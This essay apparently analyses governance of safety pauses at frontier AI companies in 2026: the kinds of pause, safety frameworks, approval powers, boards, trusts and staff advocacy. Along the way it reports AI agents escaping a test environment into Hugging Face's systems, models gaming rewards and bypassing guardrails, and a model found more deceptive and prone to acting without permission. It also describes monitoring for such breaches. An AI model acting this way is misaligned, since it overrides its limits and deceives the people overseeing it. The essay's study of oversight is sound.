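# Corporate governance and staff advocacy for safety pauses at frontier AI companies

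## Safety pauses and the people who can call them

A frontier AI company trains some of the world's most capable AI models. In a safety pause, the company stops or delays a training run, its own staff's use of a model, or a public release because of risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both announced pauses in 2026.

OpenAI had to decide that summer whether to go ahead with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL), the later part of training, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) had broken out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the top level of cyber danger in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's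 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout the August announcement and did not name who made the decision. Who could have made or reversed it depends partly on how far along the model was.

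### What a pause stops at each stage

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data. A pause at this stage mostly means delaying the start. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it moved the pretraining of its next frontier model to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company loses time by waiting, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The benefit is that nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet. However, the delay doesn't affect the company's older models or any reinforcement learning on them.

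During RL, a model writes and runs code and calls on other software, so training can do damage before there is a product to sell. Models also learn to game their rewards, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes them as getting better at this as they grow more capable, including by bypassing guardrails when cheating scores higher. To pause at this stage, a company stops the run and keeps a saved copy of the model to resume from. The pause can be limited to certain runs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to see which could safely resume. OpenAI said this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its new monitoring continues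 after the pause, and OpenAI estimated that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors.

When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external release, with a safety review before a model can advance. A pause here takes the model away from the company's own engineers, so the company loses research speed rather than sales, which may be harder to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer,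 mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A company that pauses internal deployment would therefore give up the use of a model that speeds up its work. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had paused.

Release is the stage the public sees. A company that holds back a release loses revenue and perhaps customers, and addresses only part of the danger. OpenAI distinguishes severe cyber harm caused by malicious people using a model from harm caused by the model taking unauthorized actions without any malicious user. Keeping a model private prevents most malicious use, though thieves can still steal it. But a model can take unauthorized actions during internal development as well as after release, as the Hugging Face agents did without a public launch.

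Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at both companies have been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new models at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That seems right, and some of the rules also apply less fully to internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

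### Four decisions that go by one name

The word "pause" covers at least four different decisions, and they end in different ways.

One kind of safety pause is a delay until a condition is met, such as Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei said no incident prompted it. The condition is real but soft, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has been met.

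A stop after an incident works differently, because something has already gone wrong and the pause lasts while people fix it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented OpenAI's August halt as a response to agents that had hacked Hugging Face and four other unnamed services. A pause can also change category. OpenAI's halt began as a stop after an incident, but for the largest run it became a delay until new safety and security requirements were in place.

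A company can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but he also quoted the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI hoped to continue developing the same base model with further reinforcement learning and build later models from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

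The last is a coordinated industry slowdown, which no company can call by itself. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. (Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.) Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards so that companies don't fall behind for being careful. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

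Neither chief executive goes further than supporting a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he thinks safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills already doubt that a technical fix exists and want companies to quit training new models. They and Amodei disagree mainly about whether the control problem can be solved with more time. In his September essay, Amodei recalled that he had objected to the pause proposals of 2023 by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. That question is still worth asking about any pause, but he thinks the answer has changed, because current models can deceive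 and cheat and researchers can now study how.

### Where the conditions come from

A company that promises to wait until a condition is met usually states that condition in its safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a British government guide, describes how a company would set the thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the protections aren't in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that such policies share.

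Safety thresholds can restrict a model's release or its development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, which OpenAI later assigned to Astra, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans. But companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, then rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

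*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A missing or weak argument is enough to stop work, whereas under a threshold rule work continues until a test detects danger. Requiring a safety case is therefore a much better default for anyone who worries about dangers the tests might miss.

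It is unclear whether anyone can yet write a good safety case for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues, yet calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds limitations in how AI alignment researchers have approached safety cases and looks to established safety engineering for remedies. When Anthropic published its own sketches of safety cases, it thought a full version could easily run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably unachievable.

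### Who holds which power

Many people can argue for a pause and rather few can order one. Formally, the powers are these:

- Researchers build and run the training. They can stop a job they operate when company rules tell them to, as in OpenAI's 30-minute procedure, but they don't decide whether a major run goes ahead.
- Safety teams test models and recommend safeguards, and their recommendations bind only where company rules say so.
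- The chief scientist directs research. OpenAI's September guidelines for RL runs also give the holder of that post a veto, alongside the head of safety and a research lead or vice-president, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.
- The chief executive runs the company on authority delegated by the board, and can normally order or lift any pause.
- The board can overrule the chief executive, or dismiss them.
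- Shareholders vote on directors and some major transactions, and can sue. They cannot order a training run to stop.
- Outside evaluators inspect and report, on terms the company has agreed. OpenAI announced its first such arrangements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026.
- Government has whatever power a statute or a court order gives it. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". Amodei has since proposed, Mathur reports, that regulators should be able to block training as well as release.

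### Directors, judges and votes

The for-profit companies behind ChatGPT and Claude are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages a corporation or directs its management, so a chief executive who halts a training run is using authority delegated by the board. Directors' two main duties are the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's.

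Shareholders who sued over an expensive pause would probably lose. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which a judge presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and leaves their decision alone unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption. The rule therefore protects a board with no conflict of interest that reads the evidence and stops a training run. It does not force caution, however, because it gives much the same protection to a board that reads the same evidence and lets the run proceed.

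This protection has limits. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Applying the case to AI takes some extrapolation, but directors of an AI company who never asked about model safety could also face liability. Directors who asked, listened and went ahead anyway probably would not.

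Voting control matters more in practice than lawsuits do. Whoever holds enough votes to choose the directors can replace a board that pauses, or one that refuses to, and voting power need not match financial stake. Some companies issue shares with extra votes, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta while owning a minority of its stock. Others give a separate body a role in choosing directors, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

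OpenAI's and Anthropic's for-profit companies are both public benefit corporations. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sacrifice profit must be able to explain how shareholders gain in the end. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. This makes a costly pause easier to defend but doesn't require one, because the statute protects informed and disinterested balancing decisions in either direction. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public who fear the next model have no claim under the statute.

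### Voice and exit

Most employees have no vote in these decisions, but they do have the two options that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and then they no longer press for change from inside. Hirschman had seen this with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries, partly because the customers most likely to complain had already switched.

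Researchers can influence AI companies by leaving or turning down offers, because the companies compete hard for a small pool of talent. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. But when someone resigns, the company also loses that person's work. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised the company's culture. Resigning brought his criticism to more people, but it also meant someone else would have to write the next launch report.

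Staff also do not always get to choose between the two. Shortly after OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they addressed its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warning that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

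## Who approves a training run or a release

Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which have a role in the company's approval procedure but don't normally make the decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes it. Other frontier companies also mostly leave approval to senior executives, though some of their rules barely identify who decides.

These rules are part of the safety frameworks, which companies revise often, so the date of a version matters almost as much as its wording.

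### OpenAI

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, before making that update, and its announcement still linked to version 2. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has since added separate rules for RL runs and for each stage of deployment, apparently without replacing version 2.

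Under version 2, a model such as Astra goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests for signs of a dangerous ability, with warning levels they have set in advance. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts.
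3. Staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains.
4. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose other conditions.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
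6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's decision procedure doesn't assign the tests in the first step to a particular team, so the company could reorganise its testers without changing the rules. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in October 2023 to examine dangerous capabilities and write the reports on them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

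The first results for Astra were uncertain. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would test the model further with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations, and that it was already monitoring all agentic use of Astra. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and classified the model as Critical. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are adequate to the danger. Version 2 does not define those standards, so OpenAI had to write them and then judge whether it had met them.

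In the framework, OpenAI also notes that leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership also decides whether to reappoint members, so it could decline to reappoint one who keeps recommending delay.

The group approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If an executive overrules the group, the board committee can therefore demand the record, and staff can ask about it. Requesting the summary is probably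 the best first step for an employee who doubts a launch.

Companies have to tell few outsiders about a decision before it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but its framework doesn't require it to tell a government first. OpenAI informed the White House of Astra's delay voluntarily.

The rules also apply to significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, and OpenAI can select a point during development for assessment if it forecasts severe risk before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, and the strictness of that rule depends on who decides what is sufficient.

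In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews between stages. These are stricter than the 2025 text, which requires no general review before internal use. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group might not see every case.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. As of the summer, the latest version in the company's public log was 3.3, effective 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In October, Anthropic removed a goal on internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat its own safeguards) from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that accompanies the policy, because it had met the goal. This change doesn't affect who approves a model. In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk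 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

Anthropic has a distinctive role, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to maintaining the post and had the officer approve training and deployment decisions that depended on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model had stayed below a capability threshold, or whether its safeguards were adequate, and sent their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

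This gives the officer much more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, at least on paper, but the officer is still a company insider. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who had an obvious stake in the company's research succeeding. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee can, but he may also want to do so less often.

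Claude Opus 4.6 went through this older procedure in February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two people therefore had to sign a finding that their own company considered partly subjective. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised to do this for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the rules required it.

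Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Much of the work under the new policy goes into Risk Reports, which cover all of the company's deployed models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger Anthropic's model adds when other companies' models already exist. They also explain why the company decided to continue. Anthropic can therefore call the industry's total level of risk unacceptable and still proceed.

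If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and the trust must also approve it. OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor, but the decision remains with OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's rule is better because executives under commercial pressure will find "someone else will do it anyway" the most convincing argument, and it helps if people outside management have to be convinced too.

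Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, and another it calls Model 2. It includes a section on the review that precedes internal deployment and Claude's review of the risk assessment. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight main claims in graded language. Anthropic judges unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and if such misalignment did exist, it considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Someone who approves on this basis is accepting a chain of estimates, which is harder to check than whether a test score crossed a threshold, though perhaps more honest.

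In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust a role in checking these reports. The trust can request an external review and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and it is entitled to regular briefings. Version 3.1 had already made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

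Google DeepMind set out its release procedure in version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The company runs early-warning tests for what it calls critical capability levels. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes its wider testing as a mix of automated assessments and red-teaming by specialist teams. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, and the company releases the model only after an appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. An earlier version of the framework listed DeepMind's AGI Safety Council among its examples of such bodies.

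In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattack capability, which is set below the critical level to allow time to respond. The model had not reached the critical level, so Google prepared a response and kept the model available. If the model had reached that level, a council would have had to accept the safety case. Alphabet's board keeps its general legal power over these decisions but has no specific role in Google's framework. Google also aims to tell governments about any model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

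Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, research and product teams assess whether a model could enable specific catastrophes, and other specialists review the assessment as needed. A leadership team then asks for more information, requires further safeguards or approves the model. Unless Meta can reduce the risk, it does not release a model in the "high" category and stops developing one in the "critical" category. At the time, Meta was releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. If reviewers found that one of them made a novel biological attack possible, the same leadership team that wanted to release it would decide whether new safeguards had solved the problem. This matters more at Meta than elsewhere because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

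xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 that relies more on numbers than on named people. For deployment, it required a model to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 came in under that limit. xAI also planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but it didn't say who would make the final decision on a model such as Grok 4, or who could reverse it. A numerical limit can block a launch without anyone having the courage to object, which is a real advantage. But somebody still chooses the number, and half is a very generous one.

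All three companies may have revised these procedures since 2025.

| Company and text | Final decision | Safety officer's veto | What the rules cover | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with later rules for RL | Chief executive or designate; the board can reverse | For RL runs, yes; for release, no | Release, significant internal agents, RL runs, and development at the Critical level | Findings and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions |
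| Anthropic, May 2026 | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 text); also board and trust if the case rests on marginal risk | No express veto, but the officer must approve (2025 text) | Development, internal use and release | Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A governance body | None stated | Release, and large-scale internal use for some AI research capabilities | Model cards and some safety reports |
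| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | None stated | Development and release | Some findings alongside releases |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not named | None stated | Mainly deployment | Some test results in model cards |

### Advice, signatures and vetoes

Companies use words like "review", "oversee" and "approve" for very different amounts of power. An adviser gives an opinion, and management can go ahead regardless. A required signature is stronger, because nothing proceeds until that person signs. However, the signature is one step toward approval under the rules, and an executive who also appoints the signer can look for someone more willing. A veto is an explicit power to say no, and management cannot override it.

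OpenAI's advisory group gives advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must sign off, as must the board and trust when an approval depends on marginal risk. Similarly, a Google council must accept a safety case, although the framework doesn't specify which council.

Of these five companies, only OpenAI expressly gives a safety officer a veto. Its guidelines for RL runs give one to the head of safety, among others. The veto covers training runs but not releases. The 2025 framework still reserves all final decisions for leadership, so it isn't clear what would happen if the chief executive wanted to continue after a veto. That probably depends on whether the head of safety would take the dispute to the board.

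People have also used "veto" loosely for the board's own power. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) said OpenAI's directors had a veto over deployment and development decisions. In the 2025 text, the board can reverse a decision that leadership has already made. OpenAI (2025) added, in an update on its voluntary commitments, that the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The power to reverse decisions is useful only if directors learn of the problem early enough, because a reversal does little good once a model has broken out of a training environment.

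There is a decent argument against giving safety officers vetoes, but I don't think it justifies having no veto at all. The argument is that someone who answers only for safety has little reason to weigh the downsides of a delay, and that a chief executive who fears an obstinate safety officer may appoint a timid one. A company could limit the veto to the most dangerous capability levels and let the board, but not the chief executive, override it, so that the board would hear about the disputes it most needs to know about.

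### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who manage the risks their own work creates. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

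The third line exists because the second normally works for the chief executive. Even a competent and frank safety team may depend on that executive for its budget, computing power and jobs. If the team gives the board a rosy account, directors cannot easily find out.

Schuett argued for a third line in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). The team would be organisationally independent of senior management and would continuously assess whether the company's risk management works. It could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor looking at Astra could check whether the Capabilities Report included the worst results, whether staff had tested the version that OpenAI planned to release, and whether the advisory group had received the Safeguards Report before leadership decided. The auditor wouldn't need to judge whether the release was wise. A director who has only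 a summary from management can't check these things.

All five companies have a first line, since every one of them has researchers and engineers with some responsibility for risk. The second line varies a lot:

- OpenAI's includes its safety teams and the advisory group, along with legal and compliance staff.
- Anthropic's includes its safety researchers and the Responsible Scaling Officer, although an officer who is also chief science officer belongs partly to the first line.
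- Google DeepMind has safety specialists and review councils.
- Meta has specialist reviewers, but its framework gives them little independent authority.
- xAI's risk owners look more like a first line, and its framework says little about who would challenge them.

None of the frameworks gives an internal audit team the job of checking these approvals and reporting to the board. Alphabet and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal auditors, but they may check financial controls without checking whether a model's biological-weapons tests were sound. OpenAI hires outside auditors for its security controls, which covers part of the problem. Anthropic probably comes closest to having an internal audit team, because the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Still, an occasional review of a finished report is a weaker check than a permanent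 team that can ask for internal emails.

Schuett cautions that internal audit costs money, slows people down and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find problems, and that there is little empirical evidence of its benefits. Finding such auditors may be the hardest part at an AI company, because most of the people who understand frontier training well enough to audit it are working on it themselves.

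### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Companies that fail to do so can face civil penalties. Anthropic wrote a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for this purpose instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would remain a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

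Separating the two documents makes sense because lawyers would remove the ambitious sentences from a safety policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. A company can use one document to promise the state what it is sure to deliver and keep its more experimental commitments in the other.

OpenAI (2026) similarly published a legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The legal document is stronger in at least one respect, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes to the legal document, with reasons, within 30 days. But the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework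 for details of who decides.

Critics think Anthropic's arrangement lets it make its strongest promises where the state can't enforce them. In a list of complaints discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions in favour of safety, including Anthropic's position on SB 53. The list is relevant to whether Anthropic means well, but it doesn't address the complaint about internal deployment.

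Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real", and he worries that less careful companies could satisfy a reporting law with documents that change nothing. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* similarly treats the differences between safety and compliance frameworks as a clue to which risks companies choose to prioritise.

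Calvin's objection is harder to dismiss. Having two documents is fine if the voluntary one requires more, and Anthropic's seems to do so for internal deployment, since its Risk Report describes a review before a model is used internally. But if Calvin is right about the compliance framework, that review depends on a policy Anthropic can rewrite without breaking any promise it made to California. Anthropic issued four versions of that policy between February and May 2026.

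## When a board, trust or shareholder can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic's directors could refuse to let management rewrite the safety policy, and directors at the other companies have similar power. Whether directors can use it against a chief executive depends mostly on who appoints and removes the directors.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit company it controlled. In a recapitalisation in October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation took about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The foundation controls the company despite its minority stake, because special voting rights let it appoint every member of the company's board and replace them at any time.

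The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and either could have gone to court to block the deal. They negotiated instead. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that she did not object, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Several of OpenAI's undertakings bear directly on pauses:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
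- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

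Under the first of these, an OpenAI director who votes to stop a dangerous run doesn't have to balance the interests that the law normally requires a public benefit corporation to weigh. But somebody still has to decide whether a question is about safety, and a chief executive who wanted to continue could describe the same run as a matter of research priorities or computing budgets.

Former staff had fought the restructuring when OpenAI still intended the nonprofit to give up control. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, saying it had used the nonprofit's control as a recruiting tool and had repeatedly assured staff that this control was critical. Other former employees signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the two attorneys general to stop the plan. In May, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control, so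 the critics got a large part of what they had asked for.

Their remaining objections are about how much the control is worth. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit ran the business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. Now the foundation picks the people who run the business, and they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits, so investors have more to gain from each launch.

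The overlap between the two boards seems like the bigger problem. When the recapitalisation closed, everyone on the company's board, including Sam Altman, also sat on the foundation's. Kolter was the only foundation director not on the company's board. OpenAI may have changed the membership since, but with this much overlap, foundation directors voting on whether to dismiss the company's directors would mostly be voting on whether to dismiss themselves.

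### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave trustees who don't own the company the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also gained the right to be told in advance about certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

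By October 2026 the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out who filled them. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Holders of preferred stock, the class that outside investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had left its fourth seat empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. For more than four months, the trust's appointees were therefore half of the serving directors, not a majority. The chief executive could also break a tied vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

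When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained board seats. An automatically checked entry in Longterm Wiki gives one of the thresholds in an earlier charter as 85% of voting power. But loops found no override in the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so in early October outsiders couldn't find out how many votes it took to end the trust.

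### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company had to explain its governance to investors first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

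- Class A, which the public can buy, carries one vote per share.
- Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, carries no vote except where the law requires one.
- Class E, for employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on "certain limited matters".
- Class F is a single share belonging to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.
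- Class T belongs to the trust, which can generally elect and remove a majority of the board but has no vote on general matters.

Class E, F and T shares carry no right to profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design with those of Meta and SpaceX, but neither company has anything like the trust.

The founders' voting power is separate from the trust's power to choose directors. The founders' 50.1% lets them win a vote on a merger or a shareholder proposal, but doesn't let them choose most of the directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust can choose four of the seven directors and has no say in a merger vote. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute either power.

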